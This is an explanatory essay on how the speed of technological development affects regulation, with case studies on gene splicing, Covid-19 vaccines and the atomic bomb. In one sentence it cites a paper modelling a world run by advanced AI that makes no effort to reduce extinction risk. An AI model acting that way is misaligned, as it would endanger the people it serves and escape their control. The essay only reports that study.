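A regulator may announce a rule and later prefer to drop it, and a firm that expects this can act to bring that about. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their second theorem that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

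The theorems do not define how fast is too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo place no technical limit on scaling, so their firm could go from nothing to full deployment in a single step. The regulator's limit depends on the stakes and the speed of learning. If engineers became able to scale up ten times faster and nothing else changed, that limit would stay the same but hold the firm back more. If most of the knowledge came from scaling up, though, the limit could rise quickly.

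Time can help people make a technology safer as well as judge it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe as people develop vaccines, laws or other protections, provided that making it safe is no easier at larger scales.

In 2023 many public figures signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly to allow time for learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the proposal was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is a fair argument for learning by doing, but the absence of harm is a weaker reason. In the worked example, four out of five technologies are harmless, so a regulator who rightly waits three years will usually look overcautious afterwards.

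### Learning by using the technology

If people can discover harms only by using a technology, there may be no case for waiting. Gans (2024) made this objection to an early version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the level of adoption, so it is 10 per cent when adoption is at a tenth of its maximum and rises to certainty at full adoption.

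If the gain of 1 and the loss of 10 in the worked example are now amounts per period, full use for one period has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. After that, everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. If the regulator can withdraw it, each later period has an expected value of 0.8, because the technology will be in use only if it is safe. Ignoring discounting, two later periods are enough to outweigh the expected loss from the first. So if warnings come only with use, the regulator should allow use immediately, instead of waiting three years as it should when warnings come with time.

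If the regulator can't withdraw the technology, the same trial is not worth running, because it loses 1.2 in expectation in every period and the regulator can't act on what it learns. Gans compares a regulator who can learn with one who can't, and asks whether the chance to learn should raise or lower adoption in the first period. An optimist here is a regulator who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

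| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

Even when adoption is permanent, someone who expects a technology to be harmful may want to allow a little of it, because a first period with no observed harm could justify wider use later.

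Which row applies depends on the technology. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well for products that behave much the same outside the laboratory, such as many drugs and building materials. It works less well when a product's effects depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

The ozone case belongs partly in each row. Molina and Rowland concluded from chemistry that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone, eleven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But they took up the question because James Lovelock had measured chlorofluorocarbons in the air, which was possible only because people had been releasing them for decades.

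Learning by doing also usually involves some waiting. Suppose the number of users doubles every year and doctors need two years to recognise an illness that the product causes. By then, four times as many people are using it. If adoption becomes ten times faster and the illness still takes two years to recognise, there is time for 20 doublings. That would multiply the number of users by about a million, so in practice everyone who wanted the product would already have it. Faster adoption produces the evidence sooner, but far more people may be exposed before anyone can interpret it.

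Having less time to learn about harms is a reason to learn from limited use. In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments rather than a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still contain them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a formal version, in which the regulator either releases an algorithm immediately or first tests it in a controlled setting. After a test, the regulator releases the algorithm or withdraws it. The test needs enough users to reveal the harm but few enough to make withdrawal easy, which is impossible if the harm appears only when almost everyone has adopted the technology.

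### Leaving a dangerous period sooner

The only downside of waiting considered so far is lost benefits. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that waiting can also be dangerous. They assume that existing technology already creates some risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss.

In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If the yearly risk at some level is 0.5 per cent, spending ten years there carries a total risk of about 5 per cent, while spending one year there carries a risk of 0.5 per cent. Moving faster along the same path can therefore lower the total risk but never raise it. Stopping is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain if it continues forever. Bostrom calls this kind of risk state risk, in contrast to step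 risk.

Wealth provides a second reason for speed. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so an ideal government would spend a larger share of income on safety. The yearly risk would rise while people were poor and accepted new dangers, then fall as they got richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer and spending on safety can reduce risk faster than new technology raises it.

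The gain from speed in their example is modest. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent today, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument depends on dangerous and protective developments speeding up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a striking example of what happens if they don't. Let the yearly risk at time *t* be

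(1 + *t*)^*k* × (1 + *t*)^(−2).

The first factor is the danger from technology, which grows faster if *k* is larger. The second represents policies and tools that make the world safer over time, at a pace nobody can accelerate. If *k* is 0.5, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all future time, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. If technology accelerates so that *k* is 1.5, the risks add up to infinity and the chance of survival is zero. Their own framework can therefore support slowing down when acceleration is asymmetric.

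They also assume that the government knows how dangerous each level of technology is, so faster development cannot leave it less informed. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's work, a reader of an early draft raised a related doubt, asking why the curve of yearly risk doesn't also get taller when progress compresses it into less time.

The later paper partly answers this by considering risks that come from developing technologies rather than from having them. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, speed doesn't change the total risk, because the same experiments happen sooner. But if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, for instance because there is less time to learn from the last one, faster progress can increase the total risk.

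A simple calculation combines the two kinds of risk. Suppose the world takes *v* technological steps a year. Existing technology creates a risk of *s* a year, so the risk during one step is *s*/*v*. Hurrying adds a risk of *cv* to each step. The total,

*s*/*v* + *cv*,

is lowest when *v* = √(*s*/*c*). If *s* and *c* are both 0.1 per cent, the safest pace is one step a year, with a risk of 0.2 per cent per step. At ten steps a year, the risk per step is about 1 per cent, and at one step every ten years it is also about 1 per cent. Going ten times too fast is exactly as bad as going ten times too slowly.

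A revised version of the paper reaches a similar but more general conclusion. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest growth rate may be finite but is always above zero if existing technology creates any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that this rate "may easily be high". Whether it is high depends on the real values of *s* and *c*, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks today's world is quite safe and haste is dangerous can accept the whole argument and still want to slow down.

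### Ideal regulators and real ones

These papers mostly describe what a well-informed government acting for everyone should do. If development were compressed, such a government would wait longer after a technology was ready before allowing its use, or would allow fewer uses at first. In practice, a technology may instead go into use as soon as it is finished, after much less testing.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms follow the same reasoning as the government but count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In one illustration, a sector could do damage worth four times its output, but its firms count only half of that damage. With the earlier numbers, firms would finish adopting the new technology after about 30 years instead of about 40 if it improved slowly, and after about 40 instead of almost 60 if it improved quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong order,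 since the most harmful uses can be the ones that hurt the firms themselves least. A tax on each sector could correct this, but the government would have to know how much damage each sector might do. Banning the most dangerous uses until a fixed date is cruder but still better than doing nothing.

Governments may also fail to buy more safety as their countries get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Ord that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out regulatory costs and spending that also serves other purposes. But they accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure would overturn their conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines an extreme case, a world run by advanced AI that makes no effort to reduce the danger, and finds that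 faster growth then raises the yearly risk of extinction.

Another comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* questions whether wealth makes countries more cautious. A country that fears conquest may spend heavily on dangerous technology however rich it is. In that case, growth would pay for more weapons as well as more safety.

An adaptive speed limit also requires a lot of a government, which has to measure how far each firm has scaled up, decide what the latest evidence means and stop any firm that goes too far. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. If the technology develops quickly, a government that starts to settle those questions only after the first warning may be too late for the limits to be useful.

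## Less time for institutions to respond: gene splicing and Covid-19 vaccines

Even a government that knows what to do about a new technology needs time to do it. The Texas legislature, for example, holds a regular session of up to 140 days in every odd-numbered year. If a product goes on sale in June of an odd year, just after the session ends, about 19 months pass before legislators meet again, unless the governor calls them back. That delay matters little if the product takes ten years to spread, but if it takes one year, everyone who wants it will have it before the legislature meets.

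This lag is called the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as structural, which means that replacing the officials would not fix it. It compounds the Collingridge dilemma, because regulators who have learned what to prohibit must still complete the legal process for doing so.

Agencies can write rules when legislatures are not in session, but they are slow too. According to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American rulemaking has accumulated so many cost-benefit analyses, environmental assessments and outside reviews that agency lawyers draft each rule with a future lawsuit in mind. Some agencies avoid making rules at all. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), law professor Gary Marchant recalls that around 2006 some people insisted that only binding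 law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it.

Officials also depend on developers for information. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) notes that technology companies know more about their products than governments do, and can outbid them for experts. Asking the companies is of limited help. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a cautious regulator who doesn't know how good a new technology is, and an established firm and several newcomers who do. The newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so they recommend approval whatever its effects, and the regulator learns nothing from them. The established firm already makes money, so it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market. If *n* firms are equally likely to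 have the best version, the regulator gets a believable recommendation at most 1/*n* of the time (one case in ten with ten firms), however good the technology is.

This kind of lag can hold back useful technology as well as let harmful technology through. Callander and Li give the example of FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, which dominated the existing radio business, warned the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with AM stations and television. The regulator restricted FM, and Americans waited well over a decade for better sound.

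Some of the delay is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that if regulators rushed to write rules for every new invention, they would waste much of their effort on inventions that come to nothing and write many of the other rules badly.

### A race against a growing industry

A regulator who waits may lose the power to act, even if she learns what to do in the meantime. Callander (2025) observes in *Regulating AI* that elected politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes. An industry's political strength depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, how much the public likes it, how much money it has and where its voters live. All of these tend to shift in the industry's favor as it grows. Callander mentions the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

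Like Gans, Callander assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. But in Callander's account, adoption is reversible at first and becomes harder to reverse because the industry gains the strength to block new rules. By the time the regulator works out the right rule, it may have just lost the power to impose it.

Callander makes the argument in words, but a small calculation shows where compression enters. Suppose that the industry doubles in size every *τ* years, that regulators understand it well enough to write a good rule when it reaches size *A*, and that they can no longer overrule it once it reaches size *B*. The time they have to pass the rule is

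*W* = *τ* × log₂(*B*/*A*).

If the industry doubles in size every year and *B* is eight times *A*, regulators have three years to act, so a law that takes two years to pass arrives in time. If the industry doubles every three months, they have nine months, and the same law arrives too late. Faster growth makes the law late only because passing it still takes two years; regulators know just as much, and the industry is just as strong, at any given size. If the industry becomes too strong before anyone understands it (*B* smaller than *A*), regulators will be too late at any growth rate.

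A small industry can win if it can choose who regulates it. *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting* (Yue and Wang, 2023) examines small drones in the United States from 2013 to 2019, when nobody was sure which level of government could regulate them. Trade associations lobbied state governments to override local restrictions. Early winners can also use politics against competitors, for instance by lobbying for technical standards that only their own designs meet. Callander expects later firms to copy those designs for safety, leaving other approaches untried.

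Callander proposes two remedies. The first is to decide in advance which agency has authority over a technology, and to protect that agency from the legislature. Callander asks how American finance would look if Congress had created its consumer finance regulator before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after. The second is to keep the richest parts of an industry separate from the parts with many employees and a sympathetic public. The first seems more useful when development is compressed, because a government can choose and protect an agency before knowing much about the technology. Breaking up an industry requires political strength, which the government is losing on Callander's account.

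### When more time makes worse rules

Dickinson thinks that legislators usually do too much about new technology, and that the process tends to get worse as people go from marveling at an invention to fearing it to passing laws against it. American newsstands had sold comic books for about twenty years by 1954, but that experience did not lead to a considered policy. That year the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book blaming comics for juvenile crime, the Senate held hearings, and by October frightened publishers had adopted a code that banned nudity and explicit violence and required respect for authority.

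Extra time also gives companies longer to organise. Dickinson draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation meant to restrain them, which is known as regulatory capture. A few large firms each have far more at stake in a rule than any one voter does. The firms also have the expertise that officials need, and can present their own practices as the standard everyone should meet.

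A hasty law can also be hard to correct. In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to deal with hackers. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" came to cover much more as computers spread, until a prosecutor could arguably use it against an employee who checked personal email at work. The Supreme Court did not narrow the ban until 2021.

Dickinson would rather leave most new technologies to courts applying general laws against fraud and negligence, since a standard such as reasonable care adapts to new facts without a new statute. This is sensible for harms that a court can compensate, but courts are slow and mostly act after someone has been hurt. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it in case it destroyed the earth. The court refused to delay the experiment, and a spokesperson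 said that a ruling on the merits could take several years. Some early warnings are also right, as chemists' warnings about the ozone layer were, and a history of exaggerated fears doesn't show how often.

### Gene splicing: a pause before there was an industry

Biologists were warned unusually early about the hazards of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the warning to the summer of 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, spoke at a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory course. She described a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer genes and urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz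 abandoned it. That summer, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Berg and about eighty others at a summer school in Sicily argued about the hazards until midnight.

These arguments took place almost two years before anyone made the technique work. Worry about Mertz's plan also led to a first conference on biological hazards, which scientists held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

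| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1973 | Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer join DNA from two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) and get *E. coli* to copy it |
| June 1973 | Boyer reports the result at a conference, whose chairs ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards |
| October 1973 | John Morrow, Cohen and Boyer show that bacteria can also copy frog DNA |
| April 1974 | An Academy panel led by Berg meets |
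| 26 July 1974 | The panel publishes a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments |
| 24–27 February 1975 | Scientists meet at Asilomar again, this time to discuss recombinant DNA |
| 23 June 1976 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues guidelines |

The moratorium covered only experiments that would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or link genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The letter advised caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. *Trust in Science* explains that researchers could not predict how the new combinations would behave inside living things.

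In the seven months between the letter and the conference, three working groups had time to list the hazards, collect what evidence there was and sort experiments by risk. At Asilomar about 140 people, mostly biologists, agreed to replace the moratorium with containment that matched the risk of each experiment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had suitable bacteria yet, and Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year developing a strain.

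*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, describes the conference's recommendations as the model for the NIH guidelines. The guidelines were not law, but laboratories that ignored them could lose their grants. Marchant thinks informal rules work best when backed by this kind of indirect pressure. He and a colleague examined 634 sets of informal rules for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. Leading journals, by contrast, publish stem cell research only if scientists show that they followed agreed standards. The NIH's grants gave it similar leverage over universities, but not over private companies.

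In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. Researchers at the NIH then tested a risk close to the one originally feared, by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH loosened its guidelines in 1978 and soon afterwards exempted most experiments with that strain. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it.

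With hindsight the early rules were too strict, but the scientists who wrote them did not have these results. They also chose restrictions they could loosen experiment by experiment, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit rises after good news. The restrictions caused a few years of inconvenience and delayed some research. If the fear had been right and laboratories had gone ahead anyway, nobody could have recalled the bacteria.

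A treaty would have taken longer. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It had been open for signature for almost three years. The scientists could act in seven months because only a few laboratories could do the work and the people who ran them knew one another.

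### What Asilomar left out

The scientists also saved time by keeping the agenda short. Yi reports that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Signer belonged to a group that argued scientists alone should not decide who would benefit from the technology and who would bear its risks.

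Even among biologists, the outcome depended on who took part. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids, complained that the strictest bans applied to people who worked with bacteria, and he thought the virologists had had too much influence. The earlier halt to tumour virus work had already changed who led the field by giving Cohen and Boyer, who used bacterial plasmids, an opening that Berg's laboratory had given up.

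The agenda also left out commerce, though people were already thinking about it. In November 1974, four months into the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. A Stanford official told the NIH that the university would use the patent to prevent misuse, but conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint. That restraint weakened once companies and universities were racing to produce human insulin in bacteria. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded, made its insulin gene from chemicals, and the guidelines treated synthetic DNA more leniently than DNA from human cells.

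This sequence fits Callander's account well. Berg and the other organisers wrote in the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) that the new techniques had no practical application yet. There was no industry to resist the organisers. Genentech was founded in April 1976, two months before the guidelines were issued.

A tenfold compression would have changed the order of events. Genentech was founded about 37 months after Cohen and Boyer's first success. At ten times the speed, it would have been founded in less than four months, by July 1973, nine months before Berg's panel met. The comparison is rough, since investors and lawyers might not have moved ten times faster. Scientists had begun discussing the hazards before the experiment worked, but they asked the Academy to study them only afterward, and the 1975 conference came 23 months after the first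 success. They could take that long because nobody was selling anything yet.

### Covid-19 vaccines: eleven months from genome to authorisation

Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop. The fastest before Covid-19, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Exactly eleven months later, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech.

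| Stage of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Ended in 2020 on | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the published genome to the first volunteer | 23 April | 103 |
| Early trials, to choose a vaccine and a dose | 27 July | 95 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 9 November | 105 |
| Completing the safety data and applying | 20 November | 11 |
| FDA review | 11 December | 21 |
| Total | | 335 |

Scientists had done much of the ten years' work beforehand. The vaccine used messenger RNA, a short-lived genetic instruction that makes a person's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. Researchers had spent decades learning how to stop the body from attacking such RNA. Others, working on a related coronavirus called MERS, had found how to hold the relevant protein in the right shape. This allowed Moderna, an American company, and its partners at the NIH to settle on a design two days after the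 virus's genome was published. The development interval for this kind of vaccine was therefore long, even though the last stage went quickly.

Companies saved most of the remaining time by doing steps at the same time. They ran some animal tests alongside the first human trials. Pfizer combined its early and late trials into one continuous plan so it did not have to stop and seek permission between them. Regulators in Britain and the European Union examined results as they came in, instead of waiting for a complete application. Companies built production lines and filled vials before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

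That last step was a governance choice as well as a technical one. Companies normally avoid it because most experimental vaccines fail. The US government's Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, paid for trials and factories and promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses. Several candidates failed or arrived late, and in early 2021 a contractor's factory in Baltimore contaminated up to 15 million doses of another vaccine. These failures mostly lost money, which governments could bear much more easily than another year of the pandemic.

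Governments also changed the legal route for releasing vaccines. The FDA first authorised them for emergency use, which requires evidence that a product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Full approval requires stronger evidence, and Pfizer's vaccine did not receive it until August 2021. Advisory committees decided who should be vaccinated first while the trials were still running. The American committee voted on 1 December 2020 to start with health workers and residents of care homes, ten days before the FDA authorised the first vaccine.

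### The rules that held

The emergency law would have let the FDA accept much weaker evidence than it asked for. In June 2020, the agency told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases in a large controlled trial. In the autumn it added that at least half of the volunteers should have been followed for two months after their last dose, because most harmful reactions to vaccines begin within about six weeks. The White House held up the follow-up rule for about two weeks because it made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, but the FDA published it on 6 October.

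A company can shorten a trial of effectiveness by making it bigger. If half of *N* volunteers receive a placebo, a share *r* of the placebo group falls ill each month, and the vaccine prevents a share *E* of illness, the expected number of cases per month is

(*N*/2) × *r* × (2 − *E*).

With 40,000 volunteers split evenly between vaccine and placebo, a monthly rate of 0.4 per cent among the unvaccinated and a vaccine that is 95 per cent effective, a trial would record 84 cases a month. Pfizer planned its final analysis for 164 cases, which would take about two months at that rate. It would take about 20 months with 4,000 volunteers, or if the disease were a tenth as common, so the severity of the epidemic helped to speed up the trial. Neither more volunteers nor more cases could shorten the two months of follow-up.

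Regulators could have made other choices under the same time pressure. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020 after testing it on 76 people, before the large trial had begun. The FDA itself had accepted thin evidence in March, when it gave emergency authorisation to the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June. The FDA may have been firmer over vaccines partly because they would be given to millions of healthy people, and officials knew that the US government had licensed the first polio vaccine in 1955 within hours of seeing the trial results. Defective batches from Cutter Laboratories then caused about 200 cases of paralysis and ten deaths.

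Companies had their own reasons to want strict rules, since a firm that hopes to sell a product to everyone has a strong interest in a regulator that people trust. In September 2020 the heads of nine vaccine makers promised not to seek authorisation until large trials had shown that their products were safe and effective. A simple reading of Callander would not predict this promise.

### Safety and trust

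The trials correctly answered the main question, which was whether the vaccines worked. The Pfizer trial found 8 cases of Covid-19 among people given the vaccine and 162 in the placebo group. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London later estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, or almost 20 million if one counts all excess deaths. Other researchers' estimates are considerably lower, but still in the millions.

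The trials missed some rare harms. In the spring of 2021 doctors found that the messenger RNA vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men after the second dose, and that the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines occasionally caused dangerous blood clots. The United States suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days in April after finding six cases of clotting among almost seven million recipients.

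A longer trial would probably not have revealed these effects. Suppose that a side effect appears within weeks and strikes one person in 50,000. Among 20,000 vaccinated volunteers, the chance of even one case is

1 − e^(−20,000/50,000) = 33%,

and a single case would look like a coincidence. Following the same volunteers for five years would not help, because everyone who was going to have the reaction would already have had it. Only wider use could reveal it, as in Gans's model. What did need time was finding out how long protection lasted. It turned out that protection against infection faded within months, and by then most of the trials' placebo groups had accepted the vaccine, so researchers had lost their best comparison.

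Public trust fell before any vaccine had arrived. In May 2020, 72 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they would definitely or probably get vaccinated. By September only 51 per cent said so, and 78 per cent were more worried that approval would come too fast than too slowly. Willingness rose to 60 per cent in late November, after the trial results, and to 69 per cent in February 2021, counting people who had already had a dose. This suggests that the evidence reassured many people, though the end of the election campaign may have helped too.

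The longer-term record is worse. Vaccination became a partisan issue in the United States, and in August 2025 the health department cancelled almost $500 million of work on messenger RNA vaccines. It is hard to say how much of the distrust came from the speed of development, because vaccine mandates and school closures angered many people who might otherwise have accepted a vaccine made in eleven months.

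### The complaint that regulators were too slow

Some economists and campaigners thought the FDA should have moved even faster. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States, based on the same trial. By then about 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day. The FDA had waited for a public meeting of its outside advisers on 10 December, which it announced on the day Pfizer applied. The meeting required 15 days' notice, which could account for most of the 21-day review, but the FDA could have announced a provisional date before Pfizer applied.

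Dickinson gives a general reason to expect this sort of delay. Everyone blames the FDA if it approves a harmful drug, but if it holds back a good one, the people who die for lack of it are hard to identify, and few officials lose their jobs. The agency therefore has an incentive to be more cautious than patients would want.

Still, a faster review could not have saved much time, since the review took only 21 of the 335 days. Authorising the vaccine nine days earlier would have brought forward a first shipment of only about three million doses, because factories were still increasing production. The large trial took five times as long as the review. Campaigners proposed to shorten that stage by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which needs only a few dozen people and no natural outbreak. Britain infected its first volunteers in March 2021, too late to affect the first vaccines.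 Such a trial might have shown sooner that a vaccine worked in healthy young adults, but it would have provided little evidence about side effects or about the elderly, who most needed protection.

### Which steps can go faster

Much of the apparent deliberation over a new technology is waiting. Applicants wait for a reviewer, manufacturers wait for trial results, and committees wait for applications. Money and priority can remove most of this waiting, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines, but an agency can only prioritize a few products at once. If every technology developed ten times as fast, an office that now handles 50 applications a year would receive 500, and it could not give any of them the attention that Pfizer's vaccine got. Hiring more reviewers would help, but industry may already have hired the qualified people.

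Governments can also prepare legal powers in advance. In 2004, Congress was worried about bioterrorism and created most of the emergency power that the FDA later used to authorise Covid-19 vaccines, so nobody had to draft a statute during the pandemic. Callander's advice to assign authority early follows the same reasoning. Such powers can still be misused under pressure, as the hydroxychloroquine decision shows, so governments also need to set the standards of evidence in advance.

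Public consent, like the wait for slow side effects, is hard to speed up, because people have to hear about a technology, argue about it and see that officials have listened. In July 1976, two weeks after the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt their riskier gene-splicing experiments while a board of local residents studied them. The board questioned scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance in February 1977. The process took about seven months and provided some of the public deliberation that Asilomar had left out. If the technology had been moving ten times as fast, it would have made almost six years' worth of progress in that time.

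## How the wartime schedule shaped the decision to use the atomic bomb

The biologists at Asilomar could pause their research because few laboratories could do it and nobody yet made money from it. The physicists who objected to bombing a Japanese city in 1945 faced a project that had cost about $2 billion and, at its peak, employed roughly one American in a thousand. They had about two months to object. Too little time does not fully explain the decision, because the people who had longer did not use it to debate whether to drop the bomb. A handful of officials had been discussing targets since 1943, and the new president had more than three months' notice.

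### A slow start, then a sprint

For almost three years after the discovery of fission, the American effort went slowly. In October 1939 Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Franklin Roosevelt, brought the president a letter from Albert Einstein warning that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes it as badly run and short of resources. In the summer of 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their report to Washington. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered.

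Most of the dates below come from an official history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split the uranium nucleus |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee |
| July 1941 | The British report reaches Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt asks Bush whether the United States can build a bomb, and at what cost |
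| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production |
| 17 September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| April 1943 | Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, begin designing the bomb |
| 5 May 1943 | Officials first discuss a target |
| Late 1944 | American intelligence finds that Germany is nowhere near a bomb |
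| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Roosevelt put his question to Bush 1,025 days after the discovery of fission and 1,397 days before Hiroshima. Ord calculates that the government spent about $1.8 billion in the last three years of the project, over a hundred times as much as in the previous three years.

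Officials did not use the slow years to think about how a bomb would be used, because few people in government expected a weapon. The first known discussion of a target took place in May 1943, about two thirds of the way through the development interval. Arjun Makhijani, who runs an energy research institute in Maryland, described the minutes in a 1995 article. Bush, Groves and three others thought the best target would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. They reasoned that a bomb that failed to explode there would sink in deep water, and they expected the Japanese to learn less from it than the Germans would. They also discussed personnel problems and a cover story for the neighbours of Los Alamos.

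A page from IEER, Makhijani's institute, overstates this discussion by calling it the first specific decision to use the bomb. Makhijani's own article calls it a blue-sky exercise, and Roosevelt was still asking about bombing Germany at the end of 1944.

On 7 August 1944 Bush told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that a uranium bomb would almost certainly be ready by 1 August 1945, and he was right to within days. The few people who knew about the project therefore had a year's warning of when they would have to decide whether to use it.

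### How the plan gathered momentum

*Momentum* is the pressure from past spending, plans and deadlines to finish and use a technology. In the Manhattan Project, it started with the assumption that the United States would use the bomb if it worked. Groves said in an interview for an NBC documentary, recorded around 1963, that nobody at the top had ever questioned this. The historian Alex Wellerstein relies on the interview in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, his 2025 book on President Truman and the bomb, but warns that Groves was speaking long afterwards and justifying himself.

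Roosevelt had been more tentative at the time. In September 1944 he and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". But no official body considered the question until May 1945, when the bomb was almost ready.

The spending gave officials a personal reason to want results. Congress had paid for the project without knowing what it was. In 1944 Harry Truman, then a senator, tried to investigate it, and when the War Department refused, he wrote that the department would be responsible for any waste. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would never investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war production, warned Roosevelt of relentless criticism if the project failed. Byrnes soon became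 one of Truman's closest advisers on the bomb.

Money already spent is no reason to use a weapon, because it is gone either way. But these officials worried about future blame, and an unused bomb could look as wasteful as a failed one. Groves told NBC that if the bomb had not been used, people would have asked why the government had built it. He also thought the mothers of soldiers who died after it was ready would have blamed the president.

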